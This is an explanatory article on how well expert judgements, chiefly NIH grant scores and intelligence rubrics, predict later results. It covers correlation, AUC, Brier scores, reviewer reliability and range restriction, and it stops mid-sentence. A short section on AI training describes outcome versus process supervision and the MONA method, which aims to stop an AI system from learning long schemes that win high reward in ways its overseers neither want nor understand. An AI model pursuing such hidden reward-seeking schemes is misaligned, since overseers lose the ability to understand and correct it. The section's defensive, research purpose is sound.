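# How well expert judgements of plans and work predict their results

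## What it means for a judgement to predict an outcome

Funders, journals, investors and intelligence services all ask experts to judge work before anyone can know how it will turn out. For example, a scientist might review an application for a five-year project for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The reviewer gives one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility, and notes whether the team has the expertise and resources it needs. The reviewer then gives an overall score, which under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* should reflect how likely the project is to have a "sustained, powerful influence" on its field. The reviewer has little information beyond the application itself. Any influence will show only after the team has spent the money and other scientists have used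 the findings or ignored them.

The reviewer's score is an **advance judgement**, which is an evaluation of a plan or piece of work recorded before its result exists. Anyone who gives one is a **grader**, whether they are called a reviewer, editor, rater or forecaster. The **outcome** is the later result that researchers check the judgement against, such as how often other scientists cite the project's papers. **Predictive validity** is how closely advance judgements track the outcome.

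Predictive validity is an old term in psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe how to study it: give people a test, later obtain an independent measure of whatever the test is supposed to predict, and compute the correlation between the two. The same design also suits work very different from grant applications. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, compared the rigour of each of 105 assessments by trainee analysts in the Netherlands Armed Forces with the accuracy of its predictions.

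### Reading a correlation

Most studies report predictive validity as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing the mark doesn't help predict the outcome, at least not with a straight line, and at 1 the marks and outcomes fall exactly on a rising straight line. Values in between, such as 0.3, are hard to interpret.

It helps to turn r into a bet. Draw two proposals at random and bet that the one with the better mark will have the better outcome. If marks and outcomes both follow the normal bell curve, the chance of winning is

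$$P(\text{right pick}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

This reading comes from Dunlap (1994), *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*. Each pair of proposals has a difference in marks and a difference in outcomes, and the bet wins when both differences have the same sign. If we plot these differences for many pairs, the winning bets fall in the upper-right and lower-left quarters. When r is 0, the cloud of points is round and those two quarters hold half the points. A positive r stretches the cloud along the diagonal. Rescaling the plot to make the cloud round again widens each winning quarter from a right angle, π/2, to a wedge of π/2 + arcsin(r). In a round cloud, a wedge's share of the points equals its share of the full circle, 2π, so the two wedges together hold 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of the points, which is the probability of winning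 the bet.

If a grader's scores correlate with results at an r of 0.1, the higher-scored of two plans has the better result about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An r of 0.3 gives 60%, 0.5 gives 67%, and even 0.9 gives only 86%. *CL*, a teaching note on this statistic (Wuensch, 2015), uses Karl Pearson's 1896 data on the heights of fathers and sons. The correlation was 0.40, so the taller of two fathers had the taller son about 63% of the time, slightly more often than a grader with an r of 0.3 would rank two plans correctly.

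The percentage is an average over all possible pairs, but a funding panel's hard choices are between proposals with nearly equal marks, where the chance of picking the better one is closer to 50% than the average suggests. The conversion is also a rough guide for citation counts, which don't follow a bell curve because a few papers receive a large share of the citations. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) cite evidence that people find this sort of percentage easier to understand than the traditional statistics, but Wuensch reserves judgement on that.

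### Yes-or-no outcomes and stated probabilities

Some outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a finding replicates or an event happens. The natural measure for these is the **AUC** (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. As *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on predicting the risks of surgery, explains, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than a random guess. Height again gives a sense of the scale. In an example from Wuensch, a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time, so telling men from women by height alone has an AUC of 0.92.

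AUC measures **discrimination**, the ability to give higher marks or probabilities to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. It depends only on the order of the numbers, so a forecaster who halved every probability would keep the same AUC. **Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the standard example of a well-calibrated model, in which 30% of the patients assigned a 30% chance of an event go on to have it.

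NIH words its score as a likelihood, but reviewers record a mark, and no probability corresponds to a 3. Researchers can test whether better marks go to projects that do better, but not whether the reviewers were overconfident, because the reviewers never gave a probability that could be too high.

When graders do state probabilities, the **Brier score** captures discrimination and calibration together. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Say a grader gives ten proposals a probability of success, 80% for five of them and 40% for the other five, and four of the ten succeed:

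| Stated probability | Proposals | Successes | Success rate | Squared errors, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.40 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 × 0.6² + 4 × 0.4² = 1.00 |

The errors add up to 2.40, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.24. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out how to split such a score into three parts:

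$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the task. It is the score someone would get by stating the overall success rate every time. Here that rate is 0.4, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the success rate in each row. Both gaps are 0.2, so miscalibration is 0.2² = 0.04. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each row's success rate and the overall rate. Those gaps are also 0.2, so discrimination is also 0.04. Adding miscalibration to uncertainty and subtracting discrimination gives 0.24 + 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.24.

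So this grader's Brier score is no better than that of a person who read none of the proposals and said 40% ten times. Yet the grader sorted the proposals better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71, counting ties as half. Every probability was 20 points too high, and the penalty for that exactly cancelled the credit for sorting. Had the grader said 60% and 20%, the Brier score would have been 0.20 and the AUC still 0.71. Poor calibration of this kind is easy to correct once somebody has the results to measure it with, but poor discrimination isn't, since no adjustment of the numbers will put the proposals in a better order.

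(Published Brier scores come in two versions. Merkle and Hartman add up the squared errors for both "it happens" and "it doesn't", which doubles the figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

The Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, ran a competition to predict which research findings would replicate. The entrants were automated methods, but their predictions can be scored in the same way as people's. Always predicting 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25, and Tyner (2026), in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that none of the ten teams in the first round beat that score. All fifteen teams beat it in the second round, when about 78% of the claims they rated in the top fifth replicated, against 33% in the bottom fifth. In the third round the gap was still wide, at 61% against 29%, but only eight of fifteen teams beat 0.25, even though the task was no more uncertain than before. Tyner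 attributes some of the decline to weaker discrimination and probably more of it to calibration, because the claims with the highest confidence scores replicated much less often than those scores implied. These figures slightly overstate the teams' performance because they include only each team's best model. The third round also had only 41 claims.

### Flaws in the outcome itself

All of these measures treat the outcome as the truth, though it is often a stand-in for what reviewers were asked to judge. NIH asks reviewers about influence on a field, which nobody can measure directly, so researchers count papers and citations. Cronbach and Meehl warned that in some situations "the criterion is no more valid than the test". In their hypothetical example, a researcher checks a sign of rigidity in a psychological test against a psychiatrist's rating, then learns that the psychiatrist rated one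 patient rigid partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter. That gives the researcher little reason to trust the rating over the test.

A low correlation can mean that the reviewer judged poorly or that the outcome was measured poorly. A high correlation can also mislead. If a famous name on an application raises the reviewer's score and later attracts citations, the correlation rises even though the reviewer has detected nothing about the plan's quality. Since January 2025, NIH reviewers have given most research applications no numerical score for the team or its institution, and have judged only whether they are adequate for the work. The stated aim is to reduce the influence of general scientific reputation on reviews.

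Luck also limits r, because outcomes depend partly on things nobody controls. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) repeat this point, already familiar to decision theorists, in *Behavioral Decision Theory*. If half the variation in outcomes came from accidents no one could foresee, a grader who spotted everything foreseeable would reach an r of about 0.71 (the square root of one half) and would pick the better of two proposals 75% of the time. An r of 0.3 looks less weak against that maximum than against 1. For most kinds of work, nobody knows what the maximum is. Disagreement among graders (low *reliability*) also lowers r.

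A judgement may cause the outcome it predicts, and this is the hardest flaw to deal with. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. When they tip well, he can't tell whether he judged them correctly or his service earned the tips. To find out, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, and risk losing money if his judgement was right.

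A funding agency, like the waiter, influences the outcome it predicts. NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, tells applicants that the overall impact score is the main basis for a funding decision. A good score brings money for staff and experiments, which produce the papers later used to judge the score. This tends to make the correlation between scores and results too large. But many of the rejected projects never happen, so their outcomes are missing, and a correlation from the funded projects alone tends to be too small (*range restriction*). There is no reason to expect these two distortions to cancel.

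Funding can itself change the outcome a grant score is checked against, and how much it does so depends on the outcome. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, a study of US laboratories, found that funding increased the number of papers but left their average citation rate, adjusted for field, essentially flat. Better-funded laboratories also had more successful top papers, but this held for funding that arrived after the paper as well as before it. Later money can't have caused an earlier paper's success, so good work was attracting funds. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared winners and losers of a British award, weighted to make the two groups alike, and found no significant effect on papers or citations but a large one on later research income. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites a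 competition in which applicants just above the funding line later received more than twice as much money as those just below it. Later grants are therefore a bad outcome to check a grant score against. Paper counts are doubtful, since the American and British results disagree. Of the three outcomes, citations per paper seem the least affected by funding.

### Training AI on judgements or on results

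If outcomes depend partly on luck, it may seem fairer to judge a decision by how it was made. Einhorn and Hogarth see merit in this argument but say people find it strongly counterintuitive, partly because results are visible and assessing a process is complicated. Developers of AI systems face a similar choice. **Outcome supervision** means training a system on the measured results of its actions. **Process supervision** means training it on graders' approval of its steps or plans. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a system under process supervision receives a reward at each step, while one under outcome supervision receives only the total reward for the whole attempt. Step-by-step rewards can show where a solution went wrong and help identify right answers that rest on bad reasoning, an advantage that *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested in mathematics.

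When a grader labels a step in a research plan or a business strategy, the label is an opinion that the step will help, so it is itself an advance judgement with its own predictive validity. Formal treatments tend to assume that the graders are right. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), for example, defines process supervision as providing the ground truth about each step, which is nearly true for a line of algebra. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) says that the two kinds of feedback probably agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether the success of process supervision in mathematics will carry over to fields such as medicine, law and biology.

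A developer can check a sum at once, but a plan that takes five years to play out gives no result to train on until then. In the meantime, the developer has only early proxies or the approval of graders. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) choose approval. Their method rewards each of an AI system's actions according to an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be, and never according to what it went on to cause. The aim is to stop the system from learning long schemes that earn high reward in ways its overseers neither want nor understand. Approval can be slow and expensive to produce, and they suggest using prediction markets or even whole research projects to produce it. They also accept that the system may perform worse, because it won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as excellent.

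A system trained only on an overseer's approval learns about long-term results only through the overseer's foresight. If approval correlated with eventual results at 0.1, the overseer would prefer the worse of two plans about 47 times in 100, and training would reward the system for producing that plan.

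## Checking first whether graders agree

Outcomes can take years, but a funder can find out within weeks whether graders agree by having several of them mark the same work independently. If their marks are unrelated, there is little point in waiting five years to see whether the marks predict anything, because each one depends mostly on who read the work.

**Reliability** is how closely graders agree with one another, or with their own earlier marks, about the same work. Researchers usually report it as an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the pieces of work rather than from differences between graders or from chance. A reliability of 0.30 means roughly that two graders' marks for the same set of proposals would correlate at 0.30.

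After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, the US intelligence community adopted written standards for analysis, and an office now uses a rubric to score reports against them. The scheme assumes that different evaluators apply the standards in the same way, that high-scoring reports are well reasoned, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman explain that the first assumption should be checked before the other two, which hardly matter if evaluators can't apply the standards consistently.

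With a larger team, the three researchers then measured that consistency. Fifteen raters, all with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays, scored 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. They had two hours of training and then worked alone for four days. The reliability of a single rater was 0.37, which is poor on the scale the team used. Reliability rose to 0.50 for the average of two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for all fifteen. The team advised using at least three raters, and pointed out that real intelligence problems would be harder than these self-contained ones. Three is a bare minimum because reliability also depended on which three were chosen, with a 95% interval across possible trios of 0.42 to 0.80.

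### Why grant reviewers can seem not to agree at all

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found much less agreement in grant review. The researchers recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Most reviewers scored two applications each, which gave 83 scores. The estimated reliability was zero, and the upper end of the 95% interval was only 0.14. Reviewers agreed no more in their written critiques than in their scores. The researchers concluded that the result of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

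Some people have cited this as proof that peer review is arbitrary. But NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so they came from near the top of the pile. Reliability is a share of the variation in marks. When all the proposals are good, there is little real difference between them for reviewers to agree about, while each reviewer's errors are as large as ever. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, looked instead at 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. The reliability of one reviewer was 0.34, and of the average of three, 0.61. When they kept only the best-scored applications, the estimate fell to zero once they had dropped roughly the bottom 30%. (They picked the best applications using the same scores they were analysing, which probably makes the fall steeper than it would be if someone could select on true quality.)

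So reviewers can tell a weak proposal from a strong one moderately well, but may be close to guessing when they choose among strong ones. An agency that funds a small fraction of its applicants mostly needs them to choose among strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a similar pattern using a hypothetical funding line. Pairs of reviewers agreed about which side of the line an application fell on in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the unfundable side covered three-quarters of the scale, so two reviewers could give very different scores there and still agree that an application was unfundable.

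Other estimates for a single reviewer mostly fall between these extremes. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had rejected at first and funded later. The average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one. The largest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found single-reviewer reliabilities from 0.18 to 0.29.

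The Norwegian data also show that close marks are not always reliable ones. Of the four funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers of the same application, but also the lowest reliability. Scores there were bunched together for all applications, so reviewers could give similar scores without distinguishing good applications from bad. The same caution applies to Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which found very high agreement among reviewers of European Union research grants. The study suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were generally of high quality.

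### What extra graders add

Averaging helps because graders' individual errors partly cancel, while whatever they all respond to in the work remains. Suppose single-grader reliability is 0.30, a little below the estimate for the full range of NIH applications. If we set the total variation in one grader's marks at 1, then 0.30 of it comes from the work and 0.70 from the grader's own error. Averaging three graders leaves the 0.30 alone and divides the error by three, to 0.23. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.23), or about 0.56. The general rule is the **Spearman–Brown formula**, where R₁ is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders:

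$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

With ten graders it gives 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. It can also run backwards, to show how many graders a target requires. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability. They had between three and five on average. (Conventions differ, and on the scale used for the intelligence rubric anything from 0.60 counts as good.)

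### How agreement limits prediction

A grader's random errors have no connection with the outcome, so they dilute whatever connection the rest of the mark has. The **attenuation formula** gives the size of the effect:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{marks}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}}$$

Here r_true is the correlation that error-free marks would have with an error-free outcome, and the two Rs are the reliabilities of the marks and of the outcome measure. Adding graders changes only the reliability of the marks. If one grader's marks correlate with the outcome at r₁, the average of k graders should therefore correlate at

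$$r_k = r_1 \times \sqrt{\frac{R_k}{R_1}}$$

Suppose a grader with a reliability of 0.30 correlates 0.20 with the outcome. The average of three such graders has a reliability of 0.56, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.20 × √(0.56 / 0.30), or 0.27. For very many graders, whose average has a reliability of 1, it gives 0.20 / √0.30, or 0.37. The last column of the table shows the chance of winning the bet on two random proposals at each correlation.

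| Graders averaged | Reliability | Correlation with outcome | Right pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.37 | 62% |

Going from three graders to ten more than triples the cost and adds about two percentage points. That may still be worth paying for a large grant, but someone who was hoping that a big enough panel would turn weak judgements into strong ones will be disappointed. (Noise in the outcome measure holds down every row equally, and no number of graders removes it.)

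The same formula shows why reliability limits how well graders can predict results. The average of very many graders can't have a correlation above 1 with any outcome, so a typical single grader can't have one above the square root of R₁. At a reliability of 0.30, that limit is 0.55. At the 0.08 implied by Forscher and colleagues' data, it is 0.28, at least among proposals as similar in quality as theirs.

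This cap applies to a typical grader, and an unusual one could exceed it. A reviewer who spots a fatal flaw that nobody else notices will disagree with the others and be right. Funders sometimes choose reviewers for their different expertise, and a statistician and a surgeon may disagree about a trial because each is judging a different part of it. Their average could be more informative than their low agreement suggests. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists in an application's field disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers did. Whatever its cause, low reliability is still a bad sign for a scheme that relies on one or two graders, because other graders would often have led to a different decision.

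### Errors that averaging leaves in

The Spearman–Brown formula treats everything graders have in common as a property of the work worth measuring. Averaging reduces *independent error*, such as one reviewer's bad mood or another's dislike of a method, but not *shared bias*, which pushes all the graders in the same direction.

Suppose that half of the 0.30 in the example reflects the quality of the plan and the other half reflects the graders' shared liking for confident prose, which has nothing to do with quality. One grader's marks would then correlate with quality at 0.39 (the square root of 0.15). As graders are added, reliability approaches 1, but the correlation with quality levels off at 0.71, because the average mark measures quality and prose in equal parts. Nobody could detect this problem from the agreement figures alone, since even marks awarded purely for length would be almost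 perfectly reliable.

The NIH proposals offer a possible example. Reviewers agreed more about the investigator than about any other criterion Forscher and colleagues examined, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. They agreed much less about significance, for which it would take 17 or more reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting an applicant's publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently whether or not it identifies good projects. One of the intelligence raters described a similar problem, complaining that a report had scored highly for its clear message although it "wasn't addressing the question at all". Fifteen raters applying that rubric would agree very well, but their average mark for the report would still be too high.

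High agreement among graders can't show that a grading scheme works, because they may agree only because they share a bias. Shared bias can be told apart from quality only by comparing the grades with outcomes, or with some other standard that doesn't have the same bias. Checking agreement first is still useful because low agreement can show that the scheme has a problem.

### Rubrics, paired choices and discussion

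The evidence that a detailed rubric reduces disagreement is mixed. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman found that basic training in the intelligence rubric made evaluators agree more. But the reliability of a single trained rater was 0.37, about the same as the 0.34 for NIH reviewers across the full range of applications. The comparison is loose because the two groups graded very different things, but it hardly suggests that eight carefully described criteria make a dramatic difference. Removing a criterion can also improve agreement. When the intelligence team dropped the one on visual information, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as if the team had used six raters instead.

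Teaching graders a common standard may not reduce disagreement much either. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier says that reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score, which calibration might correct. But when Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every Norwegian reviewer's scores for general harshness or leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was about particular applications. They also cite a recent review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training, which found no clear evidence that any method works.

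Asking graders to choose the better of two pieces of work removes the effect of harshness, since a harsh grader is harsh on both. The Norwegian figures suggest that this alone would improve reliability very little. A choice also discards information about how far apart the two pieces are, so any improvement in reliability would have to come mainly from choices being easier to make. Erosheva and colleagues suggest paired choices as a possible way to separate the best proposals, but they have not tried them. If two graders' marks correlate at 0.30, they will put the same member of a random pair first about 60% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the bet on two proposals. If paired choice is more reliable, graders who choose directly between pairs of the same work should agree more often than that. This comparison would not show whether either method is accurate.

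Discussion produces the most impressive but least trustworthy agreement among graders. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) had 42 experienced reviewers score overlapping sets of applications in four mock NIH panels. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 in the final scores, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. Only twelve applications were discussed by more than one panel, so the size of that fall is uncertain, but the panels showed no sign of converging on the same scores.

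For example, one application started with an average score of 3.0 in each of two panels, on the NIH scale where 1 is best. In one panel, the three assigned reviewers had settled on 4, but the chair said this was very favourable given the serious concerns they had raised, and all three moved to 5. That panel gave the application a final score of 50 on a scale from 10 to 90, while the other gave it 30.

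After a conversation like that, the three marks are no longer independent, so putting their agreement into the Spearman–Brown formula would give a figure that is much too high. A fair way to test a panel is to check whether a second panel would reach the same decision. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has done this by sending some papers to two committees.

Discussion may still improve judgements by alerting reviewers to flaws they missed. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers rated the strength of published studies, first alone and then together. Their individual overall ratings had an alpha of only 0.16, and the agreed rating matched the lowest of the three in 78% of cases. The paper describes this as strong evidence that discussion catches problems that individuals miss. That may be right, but a group that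 simply deferred to its harshest member would produce the same pattern. A funder can have reviewers record their marks both before and after discussion, then use the first set to calculate reliability and later compare both sets with the outcomes.

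## Testing grant scores when only funded projects produce results

Researchers have compared reviewers' scores for more than 100,000 NIH grants with what the projects later produced, and they still disagree about whether reviewers judge well. One difficulty is that they see results only for funded projects, which are mostly the ones reviewers liked best.

### From reviewers' scores to a funding line

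NIH sends each application to a *study section*, a panel of scientists who work in the field. At least three members read it closely and give it preliminary scores from 1 (the best) to 9. The panel usually discusses only the half of its applications with the best average preliminary scores. After the discussion, every eligible member scores the application, including those not assigned to read it closely. NIH averages these scores and multiplies by ten. In an example from NIAID's *Grant stage indicator*, an average of 1.34 rounds to 1.3 and becomes a final score of 13.

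Many applications also get a **percentile**, which is the percentage of applications that scored at least as well. Each application is compared with those the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a guide from NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological disorders. If 20 of 200 applications, including the one being ranked, scored at least as well as it did, its percentile is 10. A lower percentile is better. Because applications are ranked only against others from their own section, a section can't give them all good percentiles by scoring leniently.

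NIH's separate institutes fund the grants. About half of them used to set a *payline*, a percentile or score up to which they would normally fund every application (NIH, 2025). An institute could still decline an application within the payline or fund one outside it.

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, show how closely NIH's funding decisions followed its peer review scores. They worked at the NIH centre that runs most of its peer review, and they analysed 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008 for new R01 grants, NIH's standard grant for a single project of up to five years. NIH funded 17.4% of the applications. It funded about 95% of those in the top 10 percentiles, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles, and only 3% of those between the 35th and 40th. About 15% of the awards went to applications that would not have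 been funded if NIH's institutes had followed the scores strictly.

Competition for NIH grants is harder now. DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, a post by a pseudonymous biomedical researcher, reports that the overall success rate fell from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year. Funding was close to certain only for applications at the 4th percentile or better, compared with about the 9th before. NIH told its institutes to stop relying on paylines (score cutoffs for funding) from January 2026, though they still consider the scores. Panels are also discussing only 30–35% of applications while NIH clears a backlog, according to UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*.

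### Better scores and more citations

The best evidence in the reviewers' favour is *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), which traced the output of 137,215 R01 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. It counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that cited the grant or its papers. It left out rejected applications because funding itself helps a project produce more.

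Li and Agha added controls in stages to check that reviewers weren't just rewarding eminent scientists. The table uses figures from Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated edition of their article. It shows how much less a grant produced when its percentile was one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse.

| Held constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
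|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Study section, year and institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's past papers and citations | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, past NIH grants, university, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

Once the comparison adjusted for an applicant's past papers, the remaining controls made almost no difference. Li and Agha conclude that reviewers see something in an application that isn't in the applicant's CV. That is probably right, although reviewers may also know things about a scientist's standing that counts of papers and grants don't capture.

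With the full set of controls, a score one standard deviation worse also went with 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year. Scores predicted these top papers mainly among the grants with the very best scores. Grants near percentile 0 produced about 0.05 more such papers than grants near percentile 10, and the average grant produced only about 0.05 in total. The difference between percentiles 20 and 30 was 0.0004. Scores did not predict which grants would lead to papers that hardly anyone cited.

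### The same grants, one at a time

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from the same dataset. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because institutes were by then funding few applications with worse scores. They tested how well the percentile could separate grants with more citations than the median from the rest, and found an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. The more-cited half had an average percentile of 9.2, compared with 9.9 for the less-cited half. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, 17% earned no citations.

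(Fang and colleagues also estimate that if NIH could fund only half of these grants and went by percentile, it would fund 58% of the more-cited ones. Their other figures imply something nearer 53%.)

The two papers' figures imply nearly the same correlation between a grant's score and its results, about 0.09. In Li and Agha's comparison without controls, a score one standard deviation worse went with 18.6% fewer citations. The average grant had 291 citations, so the difference was about 54. Dividing that by the standard deviation of citations across grants, 574, gives a correlation of about 0.09. Fang and colleagues report that percentiles accounted for 0.78% of the variance in productivity, and the square root of 0.0078 is also about 0.09.

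A correlation of 0.09 means that the better-scored of two grants has more citations about 53% of the time. With so many grants, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation larger than about 0.005, so Li and Agha can be confident that the scores contain information. Fang and colleagues can also fairly say that the scores are a poor guide to any particular grant. They disagree mostly about whether to describe the average difference between better-scored and worse-scored grants or the scatter around it.

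Fang and colleagues go further and say that the scores can't separate grants between percentiles 3 and 20 at all, but their evidence for this is weaker. They found that grants at percentile 2 or better had significantly more citations than grants at every worse percentile, and found no such difference from percentile 3 onwards. However, each percentile held only about 5,000 grants. Given the scatter, the standard error on a comparison between neighbouring percentiles would be about 12 citations, while the overall trend was a loss of about 10 citations per percentile point. Most neighbouring percentiles would therefore show no significant difference even if the trend continued steadily to 20.

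They also raise a possible flaw in the original result. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while paylines became stricter. Newer grants therefore tended to have both better percentiles and more citations, which could create a correlation unrelated to reviewers' judgement. This is a fair criticism of any comparison that mixes years, including their own. It hardly weakens Li and Agha's result, because Li and Agha found an equally large difference in citations when they compared only grants from the same study section and year.

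### Budgets and smaller studies

A more serious problem is that well-scored projects get more money. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) followed 6,873 new cardiovascular grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. The grants led to 62,468 articles, of which 22% were among the most-cited 10% of similar articles from their year. Grants with better percentiles produced somewhat more of these top articles, but the AUC was only 0.52. Those grants also had bigger budgets, and the number of top articles per million dollars was not associated with percentile.

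Li and Agha's main models don't control for the size of the award. Lindner and Nakamura found that institutes cut both the budget and the length of projects, and cut them more when scores were worse. So some of the extra output of well-scored grants may simply be what extra money buys. It is unlikely to be all of it. In the last row of the table, citations fall about twice as much as publications, which works out at about 8% fewer citations per paper. The study of American laboratories in the first section found that more funding brought more papers but hardly changed how often other scientists cited each one. If that holds for these grants too, reviewers were picking up something about quality as well as steering the money. (Output per dollar isn't a clean test of reviewers either, since some good research is expensive.)

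Other institute studies found no association between a grant's percentile ranking and its results. Doyle, Quinn and colleagues (2015), in *Association of percentile ranking with citation impact and productivity*, studied 1,755 mental health grants from 2000 to 2009, adjusting for the amount and duration of funding, among other things. The percentile predicted neither productivity nor citations, while the applicant's earlier funding and publications predicted citations moderately well. Kaltman, Evans and colleagues (2014), in *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact*, found much the same for heart and lung grants after adjusting citations for field, type of article and year.

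These results suggest that reviewers add little to what a CV shows, but the samples were too small to rule out a weak association. A study of 1,755 grants would nearly always detect a correlation of 0.09 but would miss one of 0.05 almost half the time. A study of 400 grants would miss a correlation of 0.09 more than half the time. Fang and colleagues cite an analysis of about that size by the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which they say found no correlation between scores and publications. The institute's *Scoring Analysis* noted highly cited papers across the full range of percentiles, but warned that its data came from a single year.

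In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) studied a biomedical programme they couldn't name for contractual reasons. It received 2,063 applications over eight years and funded 227. Their comparison of the better-scored and worse-scored halves of the funded grants implies a correlation of about 0.18 between scores and citations for individual grants. This is about twice the NIH figure, but it comes from a small sample, and they had removed one extreme grant. They also reported that scores accounted for 44% of the variance in citations, which corresponds to a much higher correlation of 0.66. For that analysis, they averaged the citations of all grants with the same score and fitted a line through the 21 averages. Averaging removes most of the scatter between individual grants, which is what makes their results hard to predict.

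### How selection shrinks a correlation

All these studies looked only at funded projects. Lindner and Nakamura argue that such correlations can't settle whether peer review works, partly because 97% of the funded applications in their data had percentiles of 30 or better. They give the example of a test Robert Thorndike developed to select trainee pilots. Scores had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the training, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants who scored best.

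This shrinking is called **range restriction**. To see why it happens, suppose that scores and results correlate at 0.40 among all applicants and that both are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Scores then account for 0.40² = 0.16 of the variance in results, and everything else accounts for the other 0.84.

Now suppose the funder supports only the top fifth, whose scores are bunched together. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation within the top fifth is 0.468, so the variance is 0.468² = 0.219. The variance in results that comes from scores shrinks in proportion, to 0.16 × 0.219 = 0.035. Everything else still contributes 0.84, because luck and unforeseen problems affect funded projects as much as any others. Scores therefore account for 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.84) = 0.04 of the variance among funded projects, and the correlation is the square root of that, or 0.20, even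 though the reviewers are no worse at their job than before.

The general formula is

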